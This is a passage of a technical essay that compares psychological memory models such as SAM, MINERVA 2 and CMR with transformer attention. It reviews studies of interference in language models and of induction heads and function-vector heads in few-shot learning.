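SAM, the model that could not produce forward asymmetry in Kahana's tests, has a separate rule for retrieval. In the theory that Raaijmakers and Shiffrin (1981) set out in *Search of Associative Memory*, a cue leads people to sample one stored item at a time. The chance of sampling item $i$ with cue $Q$ is the strength of the link between them, divided by the sum of the cue's links to all items:

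$$P(i \mid Q) = \frac{S(Q,i)}{\sum_j S(Q,j)}.$$

Softmax attention has the same form if each strength is $e^{s}$, where $s$ is the attention score. The two also combine cues in the same way. SAM multiplies an item's strengths for the different cues. In attention, if the query is the sum of two vectors, their scores add, so the exponentials multiply.

Under this rule, an item can become harder to retrieve even if the item itself does not change. The table shows the target's share of attention when every competitor has a score of 0.

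| Target's score | 9 competitors | 99 competitors | 999 competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86% | 36% | 5% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 97% | 75% |

A lead of 4 is nearly useless against 999 competitors, but a lead of 8 still works fairly well. Training can increase the lead by making queries match the right keys more closely. The lead of 7.5 that Li measured in GPT-2's strongest induction head would keep half the attention on the right key against about 1,800 competitors. The shared rule therefore predicts noticeable interference only where training has not made the lead large enough for the number of competitors.

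After the competition, SAM samples a single item, which the person may or may not recover as a word, and then continues the search, whereas an attention head returns a blend of all the values at once. If the blend passes straight to the output and each competitor stands for a different word, a target with 5% of the attention still has far more than any single competitor, which has about 0.1%, so a model that always outputs the most probable word would answer correctly.

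Adding competitors causes wrong answers only if one of them sometimes outscores the target. If scores vary randomly from prompt to prompt, this becomes more likely as the number of competitors grows. If this variation follows a Gumbel distribution, the target's chance of scoring highest is exactly its share under SAM's rule.

### Other memory models with a similar rule

MINERVA 2, which Douglas Hintzman published in the 1980s, stores every experience as a separate trace. It compares a cue with all the traces at once, cubes each similarity, and returns the sum of the traces weighted by the cubed similarities. Like the exponential in the softmax, cubing increases the weight of the best match relative to the others. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) call such a function a separation operator in *Key-value memory in the brain*, and describe attention and several older memory models as variants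 of one scheme.

The choice of operator has a large effect. The table gives the target's share of the total weight when the target has a similarity of 0.9 to the cue and every competitor has 0.3.

| Separation operator | 9 competitors | 99 competitors |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in linear attention | 25% | 3% |
| Cubing, as in MINERVA 2 | 75% | 21% |
| Softmax, similarities multiplied by 8 | 93% | 55% |
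| Softmax, similarities multiplied by 16 | 99.9% | 99% |

CMR belongs in the first row when written as linear attention. More separation isn't always better. Gershman and colleagues point out that always taking the best match is ideal when there is no noise, but when there is noise, a small error in the cue can bring back an entirely wrong memory.

Hopfield networks are another variant, in which the keys and values are the same patterns, so part of a memory can retrieve the rest. In 2020, Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that a modern version of these networks updates its state using the softmax attention formula. An induction head needs different keys and values because it matches on one token and copies another.

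Gershman and colleagues argue that the brain also separates keys from values, with keys in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, and values in the neocortex. They see retrieval as the main limit on human memory, since there is no decisive evidence that people ever permanently lose what they have stored. On this view, much forgetting is a failure to retrieve memories that are still stored.

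Because the scheme is so broad, it provides only limited evidence about a trained model. Every attention head has a softmax by design, so the match with SAM's equation holds even in a transformer with random weights. Training shapes the scores, which the rule doesn't specify.

### Five episodes that share a token

Experiment 2 of *Beyond Semantics* tests whether models can distinguish similar episodes. Each prompt contains five three-token episodes that share the same middle token, such as P A Q, R A S and T A U, with 200 random tokens between them. The prompt ends with the first two tokens of one episode, for example R A, and the model should predict S.

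A head that matched only the A would give each of the five possible answers 20% of its attention. If a match with the preceding token added 2 to an answer's attention score, the correct answer would get 65% and each of the others 9%. The results roughly fit this pattern. Averaged over 500 prompts with different random tokens, Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and RecurrentGemma gave the correct answer the highest probability in most positions, often with smaller peaks for the answers from other episodes.

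*Beyond Semantics* presents its task as the retrieval of distinct episodes in time. But the first token of the cue identifies the episode, so the model needs no record of when it occurred. An induction head that matches two tokens in a row could do the task. The paper is also inconsistent about position effects. Its abstract reports the weakest retrieval in the middle of the prompt, but its results section reports weaker retrieval of earlier episodes in four of the models.

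Disabling the strongest induction heads often spread the probability across the five answers, as we would expect if these heads had been separating the episodes. Disabling randomly chosen heads generally had less effect, but disabling 50 or 100 of them sometimes changed the predictions considerably. The paper shows these transformer results only in graphs, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

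In the state-space experiments, disabling the 5% of internal channels that contributed most to the correct answer weakened retrieval by 64% in Mamba and 65% in RecurrentGemma, compared with 27% and 44% for random channels. Retrieval in Mamba also suffered from interference between episodes, even though Mamba has no attention heads and no softmax over earlier tokens, so interference alone is poor evidence that a system uses SAM's rule.

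### Values that keep changing

In a standard test of proactive interference, people learn to associate a cue with one word, then with another, and have to recall the latest. Wang and Sun (2025) adapted this test for language models in *Unable to Forget*. They updated the values of 46 categories, such as a style of art or a type of tool, between 3 and 400 times each in a mixed order. The model then had to give the latest value in each category.

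Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, and it fell more slowly in larger models. Most errors were old values from the right category. With few updates, these were usually values from just before the latest one. With more updates, they came from further back, and with the most updates, models increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

The ratio rule predicts a decline of about this shape. The target's share follows an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of the number of competitors, and the curve is nearly straight in the middle. The share falls from 90% to 10% as the number of competitors grows 81-fold.

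Some other results fit the rule less well. In one experiment, Wang and Sun kept the list the same and varied only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly always right with two categories but was right less than 5% of the time with 46. Each category had the same number of old values in both cases, so competition within a category can't explain the drop. Grouping each category's updates together also left the number of competitors unchanged, but accuracy stayed near 100% up to a certain number of updates and collapsed beyond it.

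The comparison with people relies on earlier studies, in which more interference eventually stopped impairing memory further, and people could deliberately set aside information when told to forget it. The models showed no such plateau. Instructions to forget earlier updates improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates, and the models' errors clustered around values given just before the instruction. Inserting a fake question and answer, as if the earlier task were finished, worked much better. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash was as accurate at 150 updates as it otherwise was at 30 to 45.

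These tests ended in May 2025, and some later models have overcome simple versions of the problem. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 prompts correctly after 256 overwrites of one variable, while the older GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of them. On logs of 2,048 dependent operations, GPT-5.6 Sol gave only 9 correct answers out of 40, and Claude Opus 4.8 gave only 18. But those logs require working out the current state step by step, so the errors may come from faulty tracking rather than competition between memories.

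### The first value and the latest value

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) used the same kind of list to compare the two types of interference. They asked 39 models for either the first or the latest value in each category. Average accuracy for first values was still 96% with 50 values per category and fell to 25% with 300. For latest values, it fell from 94% with three values to 3% with 300. Every model did better overall with first values, whereas people who learn word pairs usually find the older associations harder to recall.

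The number of competitors can't explain this asymmetry under the ratio rule, because it is the same for both questions. The first value must have a better score or some other advantage. Chattaraj and Raj suggest attention sinks and the extra influence of early tokens, but they did not test either explanation. A simpler possible explanation is the order of the list. It seems to have opened with one value for each of the 46 categories, so a model could find all the first values in a single block, while the latest values were scattered among other updates.

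Some of the numbers also look wrong. GPT-5 and o1 have the same overall score for first values, 186.4 out of a maximum of about 188, although GPT-5's accuracy with 300 values was 38% and o1's was 100%. By my calculation from the scoring formula, a model with 38% accuracy at 300 values could score at most about 182. The general advantage for first values is too large to depend on one entry, but the rankings of individual models may be unreliable.

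The studies also disagree about which old value models choose by mistake. Chattaraj and Raj found that errors tended to come from early in the list when there were few updates. Guo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B usually returned the most recent old value when there were two or four to choose from. A general human-like pattern of errors should not depend so much on the format of the list.

### Heads that favour old values

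Guo and colleagues traced interference to particular attention heads, after first confirming that old values cause the errors. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect on lists of the same length without overwrites. With overwrites, 331 of its 333 errors were old values of the right variable. In a related set of dialogues, a simple classifier could usually read the current value from the model's final layer even when the model answered incorrectly. The information was still available, as in the retrieval account of human forgetting, although this doesn't show that the model was using it.

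The most detailed work was on Pythia-160M, a model small enough to test every head. The table compares two heads on correct answers and on errors. The lead is the current value's attention score minus the highest score of any old value.

| Head | Lead, correct answers | Lead, errors | Attention to current value, correct answers | Attention to current value, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L8H10 | 1.70 | −0.26 | 75% | 40% |
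| L8H2 | 1.86 | −6.31 | 57% | 8% |

The information that the heads would copy from the current value hardly changed, so the errors came from the matching. Disabling the heads that promoted old values corrected 38% of errors on new examples. Disabling random sets of heads from the same layers corrected 9% on average, with a 95% range of about 1% to 30%. Replacing only the inputs to L8H2's keys with those from a successful run closed 75% of the gap in the final answer scores, compared with 6% for random inputs. This result is much more specific than the ablations of induction heads because it traces the matching failure to the keys.

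*When Context Changes* explains the errors with a one-layer model in which many old values can together attract more attention than the current one. It also draws an explicit analogy with SAM. In L8H10, however, the current value seems to lose attention mainly to one high-scoring old value rather than to many. If four old values had all scored 0.26 more than the current value, the current value would have received about 16% of the attention. With one such competitor, it would have received 44%, which is much closer to the observed 40%. These measurements are averages over many examples, though, so the comparison could be misleading.

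The mechanism may differ in larger models. In Qwen, old values' share of attention was 19 percentage points higher on errors than on correct answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 1 point, which is indistinguishable from zero. Forcing attention towards the current value corrected 395 of the 467 errors in which Llama gave an old value, but the method relies on a program that already identifies the right value. The result shows that attention can change the answer, but it does not establish that misplaced attention caused the errors.

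*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling one attention head in Gemma-2-2b-it increased the correct answer's lead over a competitor, while disabling another reduced it. Whether interference appears may therefore depend on the balance between heads that favour different answers. SAM doesn't represent this balance because it has only a single set of strengths.

### Where human forgetting is absent

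At lighter loads, language models hardly forget. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models for *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*. In the digit span task, people saw digits one at a time and then typed them in order. They recalled 6.88 digits on average, while every model recalled lists of up to 20 perfectly. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and much smaller ones such as Llama 3 8B.

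For a transformer, this is a copying task, because the digits remain in the prompt. The ratio rule is compatible with perfect recall, since a score lead of 5.9 over each of 19 competitors gives the right digit 95% of the attention. The models were also near perfect on a task that required remembering where each person currently lived as people kept moving to new cities. That task resembles the overwriting tests but has far fewer updates.

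Telling the models to imitate people with limited memory made little difference on most tasks. Wang and colleagues had more success when they made a model summarise the material in at most four notes and answer from the notes alone. This brought the scores closer to human ones, but the mistakes were still different:

| Digit span | People | Models told that human memory is limited | Models with four notes |
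|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong digit after another wrong digit | 71% | 56% | 94% |
| Typical error | Often the wrong number of digits | One or two wrong digits in a list of the right length | A list that stops early |

When models were told to imitate people, 87% of their wrong answers had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's wrong answers. A model can therefore match the average human score without forgetting the way people do.

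The difference matters to researchers who use language models to study how people read. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025), Oh and Linzen identify near-perfect memory for earlier words as one reason language models' predictions are becoming less like people's.

### Adding forgetting to GPT-2

Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) made an early attempt to close this gap in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*. They showed 100 people passages from spoken stories, one word at a time, and occasionally asked them to predict the next word. Each passage appeared two to four times in a row. People's predictions improved a little with each repetition, whereas GPT-2 Small's were almost perfect from the second presentation onwards.

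For one passage, the correlation between human and model accuracy on individual words was 0.87 on the first presentation, 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. Part of this fall is a ceiling effect. Once the model gets nearly every word right, its accuracy barely varies, so it can't correlate strongly with human accuracy.

GPT-2's attention showed an induction pattern from layer 6 onwards. Vaidya and colleagues then biased the attention scores towards recent words. The bias declined as a power of distance, as human memory often does over time. They fitted the bias to human answers on one passage and tested it on the others. In layer 6, it raised the correlation by about 0.2 on repeated presentations and lowered it by about 0.03 on the first presentation.

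The abstract says the bias is added to specific attention heads, but the researchers fitted it to all 12 heads in one layer at a time. It helped in every layer, including the early ones without an induction pattern. The result therefore doesn't show that induction heads are the only source of the difference, although a change in an early layer could affect heads in later layers.

The changes also made the model worse in general. Changing layer 6 raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by more than 40% on ordinary text. Changing layer 9 was a better compromise, raising perplexity by about 15%. The study had no control that made the model worse in some other way. Without one, the higher correlation is hard to interpret, because almost any damage that lowered GPT-2's near-perfect accuracy would let that accuracy vary again and might raise the correlation.

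It is also unclear how much the power law contributed. In layer 6, the bias mainly moved attention to the current word, at distance zero, where the printed formula gives an infinite value, so the program must have handled this case differently. A bias towards only the current word, which would not be based on the shape of human forgetting, might have worked just as well.

### Where the resemblance lies

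The clearest resemblance is in the retrieval rule. SAM and softmax attention both divide an item's match by the total for all items, so other items can make a memory harder to retrieve while leaving it intact. This also explains the one broad similarity in errors, that people and models tend to confuse values that share a cue. Guo and colleagues corrected some of Qwen's failures by renaming the variable in earlier entries while keeping the values and positions the same. People's recall recovers in a similar way when a new list switches to a different category of words.

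Beyond that, human and transformer errors have little in common. Transformers can copy 20 digits without a mistake, have more trouble with the latest value than with the first, and benefit little from instructions to forget. The shared rule is compatible with these differences because it allows almost any result given the right strengths. SAM bases its strengths on a theory of how people study and rehearse, while a transformer's strengths come from training, which SAM doesn't cover. The heads in Pythia-160M are good evidence for a circuit that causes interference, but researchers found them by testing every head, without a prediction from SAM about which ones they would be.

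A more demanding test would compare lists that repeat one old value with lists whose old values all differ. Suppose the current value has four times the strength of each of eight old entries. If the old entries all hold different values, the current value gets 33% of the attention and each old one gets 8%, so the current value should win. If all eight hold the same old value, that value gets 67% in total and should win instead. A model that fails equally often in both cases would need another explanation, such as a single old entry that outscores the current one. Testing people on the same lists would show whether their errors also depend on repetition.

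## Whether recall-like heads explain few-shot learning

A memory model predicts which stored item a person will recall next, so its prediction is always something the person has studied. Few-shot prompts often require an answer that is not in the prompt. For example, a language model should predict "late" after "hot: cold, tall: short, early:".

An induction head can't produce "late" by copying. "Early" has no previous occurrence to match, and the final colon matches two earlier colons, which were followed by "cold" and "short". The examples show which relation to apply, but the word "late" must come from what the model learned in training. CMR has the same difficulty. Its long-standing associations might lead from "early" to "late", but they might equally lead to "morning", and CMR has no mechanism for inferring from two examples which kind of association to follow.

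### The case for induction heads

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They suggested that large models complete patterns approximately, in addition to copying exactly. After A\* B\* … A, such a model would predict B, where A\* is similar to A and B\* is similar to B. In the antonym problem, "early" could match "tall" because both are adjectives, but something would still have to turn "short" into "late".

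Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, measured how disabling induction heads affects few-shot accuracy. They ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by induction score and disabled the top 1% or 3%. As a control, they disabled random heads from the same layers. In some tasks, the model had to label a string of letters "Foo" if it followed a pattern, such as X H X H, and "Bar" if it did not. The table shows Llama's accuracy with ten examples, where guessing would give 50%.

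| Pattern | Intact | Top 3% of induction heads disabled | Only their induction pattern blocked | Random 3% disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | 91% | 52% | 59% | 80% |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 92% | 53% | 59% | 85% |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | 80% | 51% | 52% | 72% |

For the fourth column, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads running but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens. Accuracy fell almost as much as when the heads were disabled, which links the damage to a particular attention pattern and not just to particular heads. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern often lowered accuracy more than disabling the heads did. A blocked head has to attend to other tokens and may add irrelevant information, so interference could explain part of the drop.

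The same heads also mattered in ordinary language tasks. In Llama, disabling the top 1% cut the benefit of ten examples by 64% in a task that involved judging whether sentences were subjective, while disabling random heads cut it by 12%. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), disabling all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences, but a model with 3 billion parameters still did better than chance.

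These results show that induction heads contribute to some few-shot tasks. But the labels "Foo" and "Bar" both appear in the prompt, so a head can answer correctly by finding a similar example and copying its label. The serial recall task that Bajaj and colleagues used is also few-shot in format, but every answer is copied from the prompt. Neither kind of task shows how a model produces an answer that isn't in the prompt, such as "late".

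### One vector for a whole task

Two groups found in 2023 that a model can condense its examples into a single vector. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts in which an arrow joined each input to its output. They copied the residual stream at the last arrow from an intermediate layer and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed a new query without examples. The vector came from a prompt with a different query, so it could not contain the answer to the new query.

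Across 18 tasks and seven models, this procedure preserved about 80% to 90% of normal few-shot accuracy. Without the vector, the models reached only 10% to 20%. Hendel and colleagues also tested what happens when the vector and the examples come from different tasks. When the examples showed a LLaMA model how to give the next letter of the alphabet but the vector came from a capitalisation task, the model capitalised the letter 77% of the time, even though it could still attend to the examples.

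Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar vector to particular attention heads. They shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed a consistent relation. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts for the same task, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The heads with the largest average effect are function-vector heads. Adding up their average outputs gives the function vector for task $t$:

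$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_h^{\,t},$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of selected heads and $\bar{a}_h^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $h$. In GPT-J, a model with 448 heads, the set has only ten. The next table shows accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, before and after the researchers added the vector about a third of the way through the layers.

| Model | No examples | With vector | Shuffled examples | With vector |
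|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6% | 58% | 39% | 91% |
| GPT-NeoX | 7% | 57% | 33% | 91% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8% | 84% | 52% | 97% |

The test included only queries that the model answered correctly with ten normal examples, so these figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. Since the vector is an average over many prompts, it can't hold the antonym of each new word. It specifies the task, and the rest of the network produces the answer. The vector often encodes the kind of word to expect, such as the names of capital cities, but Todd and colleagues found that this information alone was not enough to recreate the vector.

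Function-vector heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples, as an induction head would from the final colon. But in an antonym task, their output leads the model to an antonym that isn't in the examples, while an induction head's output favours repeating one of the example answers. A head's attention pattern can therefore resemble recall even when the head uses the attended information for something else.

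Later work examines how the examples in a prompt combine. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the task vector is a weighted sum of the examples, and *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) separates a single prompt's vector into contributions from individual examples. MINERVA 2 also retrieves a weighted sum of stored examples, but the task vector identifies a task instead of an item.

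### Comparing the two kinds of head

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, the top 2% of each kind had no heads in common. But the strongest heads of one kind usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other kind's score.

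This overlap could have misled earlier studies. When Yin and Steinhardt disabled the strongest induction heads, few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks fell more than when they disabled random heads. They then repeated the test but left the top 2% of function-vector heads intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random ones. Disabling function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially when they left the top induction heads intact. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

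The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect. Yin and Steinhardt selected function-vector heads by their effect on correct answers in 26 other few-shot tasks, but selected induction heads by their attention to random tokens. We would expect the first method to find heads that matter for few-shot learning. Removing many induction heads from large models did little harm to few-shot performance. This result is more informative, but it applies only to heads that specialise in induction, because heads that scored highly on both measures were not removed.

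*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) finds that, in three Pythia models, some function-vector heads that are sensitive to the examples' answers work against the correct prediction. Disabling a group of function-vector heads can therefore remove both helpful and harmful effects.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the comparison in three new models based on a 3-billion-parameter design. One was a standard transformer, one started with four layers and grew by duplicating layers during training, and one ran the same block of eight layers twice. Function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot accuracy than induction heads in all three. But disabling larger numbers of induction heads reduced accuracy more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one. How much a model relies on induction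 heads therefore depends partly on its architecture and training.

### Training a model without rewarding copying

Induction heads might matter during training even if a finished model can do without them. In seven Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the strongest function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction.

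Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations for why some heads' induction scores fall. These heads may first learn induction, a simple mechanism, and later replace it with a better one. Alternatively, they may perform both functions, and their scores fall because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt prefer the first explanation and suggest testing it by removing induction heads during training.

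Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one, called HAPAX, they excluded a token from the loss if the model could have predicted it by finding an earlier occurrence of the preceding token and copying what came next. This excluded 31.7% of tokens.

After 5,000 training steps, the normal model continued a repeated random sequence correctly 94% of the time, while HAPAX did so only 13% of the time. A control model trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random also reached 94%, so HAPAX's poor copying came from which tokens the researchers excluded rather than how many. Twelve heads in the normal model reached an induction score above 80% at some point in training, compared with one in HAPAX.

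Şahin and colleagues then gave both models 34 few-shot tasks that require more than copying. In some tasks, the right answer can appear in the examples by chance, so they also tested prompts whose examples did not contain it.

| Tasks | Normal model | HAPAX | Normal model, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic (4) | 30% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| Translation (8) | 4% | 6% | 4% | 6% |
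| Knowledge (11) | 18% | 19% | 12% | 21% |
| Algorithmic (8) | 29% | 27% | 26% | 32% |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39% | 9% | 5% | 18% |
| All 34 | 21% | 20% | 15% | 22% |

HAPAX's overall lead in the last two columns probably exaggerates its ability to learn tasks. Its training discouraged repetition, which is an advantage when every answer in the examples is wrong for the new query. The linguistic and translation tasks give a fairer comparison because excluding the answer from the examples barely affected them. HAPAX did better on both, although neither model could translate well.

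Function-vector heads still formed in HAPAX, and disabling them still harmed performance, so few-shot learning does not require strong copying to develop first. A weaker version of the stepping-stone idea is still possible, because HAPAX kept some heads that find the token after an earlier match. Six of the ten strongest such heads lowered the probability of the token they found, so if matching helps function-vector heads to form, it can do so without copying. The main comparison used one training run per model, but two further runs and a larger pair of models gave similar results.

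### Why the measure changes which heads look important

Induction heads affect how far prediction error falls over a text much more than they affect few-shot accuracy. In Yin and Steinhardt's models with more than 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads reduced this fall more than disabling function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Kapl and colleagues found the same pattern.

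One reason is that the measured fall in error includes all the gains from copying, and there is more to copy late in a text. When Şahin and colleagues measured the fall only at positions where copying could not help, the normal model no longer showed the sudden improvement that usually occurs when induction heads form.

The other reason is arithmetic. The measure subtracts the loss at the 500th token from the loss at the 50th, so it misses any damage that affects both equally. Suppose that disabling each kind of head has these effects:

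| | Loss at 50th token | Loss at 500th token | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Function-vector heads disabled | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Induction heads disabled | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 |

Disabling induction heads leaves the model as bad at the 500th token as disabling function-vector heads does, and disabling function-vector heads does more harm at the 50th. But only the induction heads appear to matter for in-context learning. Kapl and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they disabled 9% of heads. The damage from losing function-vector heads appeared early in the text and then levelled off, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing.

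Ji-An and colleagues disabled CMR-like heads and measured how much the model's loss still fell over the context. Their result therefore doesn't show that those heads help a model learn a new task from examples.

### Retrieving a meaning and applying a rule

Some few-shot tasks combine retrieval with a rule. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, using a theory from the psychology of reading that says people can read a word by converting its letters into sounds or by going directly to its meaning. Damage to the first route can leave the second intact, as in a patient with a brain injury who read "canary" as "parrot".

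Feucht and colleagues identified two similar routes in language models. Token induction heads copy the next token, while concept induction heads attend to the end of the next word and carry its meaning. Disabling token heads in Llama-2-7B stopped it from copying nonsense but not from translating or giving synonyms and antonyms. Disabling concept heads had the opposite effect. With 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased sentences when it should have copied them. Results were similar in two other models but less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

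These experiments used two parallel lists, such as ten Spanish words followed by their English translations, so the model had to find the right word in the first list before translating it. A further experiment separated these steps. Feucht and colleagues took the output of the concept heads while the model translated a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted it while the model translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then gave the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. When they replaced the output of the function-vector heads instead, the language changed and the meaning stayed the same.

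The concept heads' step is a form of recall, since it retrieves a particular item from the prompt. CMR-like heads could belong to either route. Ji-An and colleagues used single-token words, so the next token was also the end of the next word.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports a similar division of labour in Gemma 2-2B, where a function vector supplied the rule but the model still needed other heads to produce the answer. In one task, the third item had to repeat the first (ABA). Without examples, the model was right 1% of the time. Adding the function vector raised accuracy to 86%, while random vectors of the same size left it below 1%. With the function vector still added, disabling nine retrieval heads at the query reduced accuracy to 13%.

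### Copying the nearest example

Exemplar models, another family of memory theories, might fit few-shot learning better than CMR does. They assume that people judge a new item by its similarity to remembered examples, without forming a general rule. In most few-shot tasks, the nearest example and the rule lead to the same answer, so it is hard to tell whether a model is comparing examples or applying a rule.

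Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task in which they lead to different answers. The idea draws on an old debate about whether people form words by rule or by analogy with words they know. Each prompt defines four endings for made-up words, for example -il for small, -or for big, -um for one and -nak for many. It then gives three combinations and asks for the fourth:

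| Meaning | Word |
|---|---|
| Small, one | gib-il-um |
| Small, many | vok-il-nak |
| Big, one | zud-or-um |
| Big, many | wug-? |

The rule gives wug-or-nak, while copying the endings of the other "big" word gives wug-or-um. Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight the rule's answer, and three had no strong preference. Size did not determine which answer a model preferred, since Pythia-12B copied and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the rule.

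Yang and colleagues also followed OLMo-2-7B through training. At first, the ending of the nearest example influenced the model's choice of form more than the word "many" in the question did. This reversed between 336 and 630 billion training tokens. But the model did not beat chance at choosing the right form until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and could not reliably produce it unaided until about 3.6 trillion.

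The models seem to have been unable to use the rule even without copying. In a smaller model, the researchers trained the ten heads that most favoured the copied answer to ignore the misleading ending. This worked almost completely, but the model still never produced the correct form. A larger model learned to produce it after further training on documents that contained definitions of endings followed by questions about them.

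A simple exemplar account therefore fits some models and some stages of training, but not the models that apply the rule. A more flexible exemplar model could still produce the right answer if it selected each ending separately and used only number for the second, because it would then retrieve -nak from "small, many". The experiment distinguishes copying a whole pattern from combining its parts, which is a narrower question than whether a model relies on exemplars.

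### How much of in-context learning is recall

Recall reasonably describes what a model does when it repeats a phrase, looks up a value or copies the label of a similar example. These cases make up a substantial part of in-context learning as measured by falling error. The 31.7% of tokens that Şahin and colleagues excluded roughly indicate how common exact repetition is, although a model could predict many of them, such as "the" after "of", without using the earlier occurrence.

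Recall explains only how the model retrieves an item in translation from a list and in the ABA task, and it explains very little of the antonym prompt. In that prompt, the model gathers information from the examples, uses it to identify a relation, and then produces a word that was never in the prompt. CMR has no counterpart to the last two steps.

An experimenter could measure how much a given model relies on recall and how much on the rule by using a prompt where the two disagree. The prompt could contain many correct antonym pairs and one false pair, "tall: blue", and then end with "tall:". Recall would give "blue" and the rule would give "short". Disabling induction heads should therefore move the model towards "short", and disabling function-vector heads should move it towards "blue". If disabling either kind of head had the same effect, recalling an item and applying a rule would be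 less clearly separate than these studies suggest.
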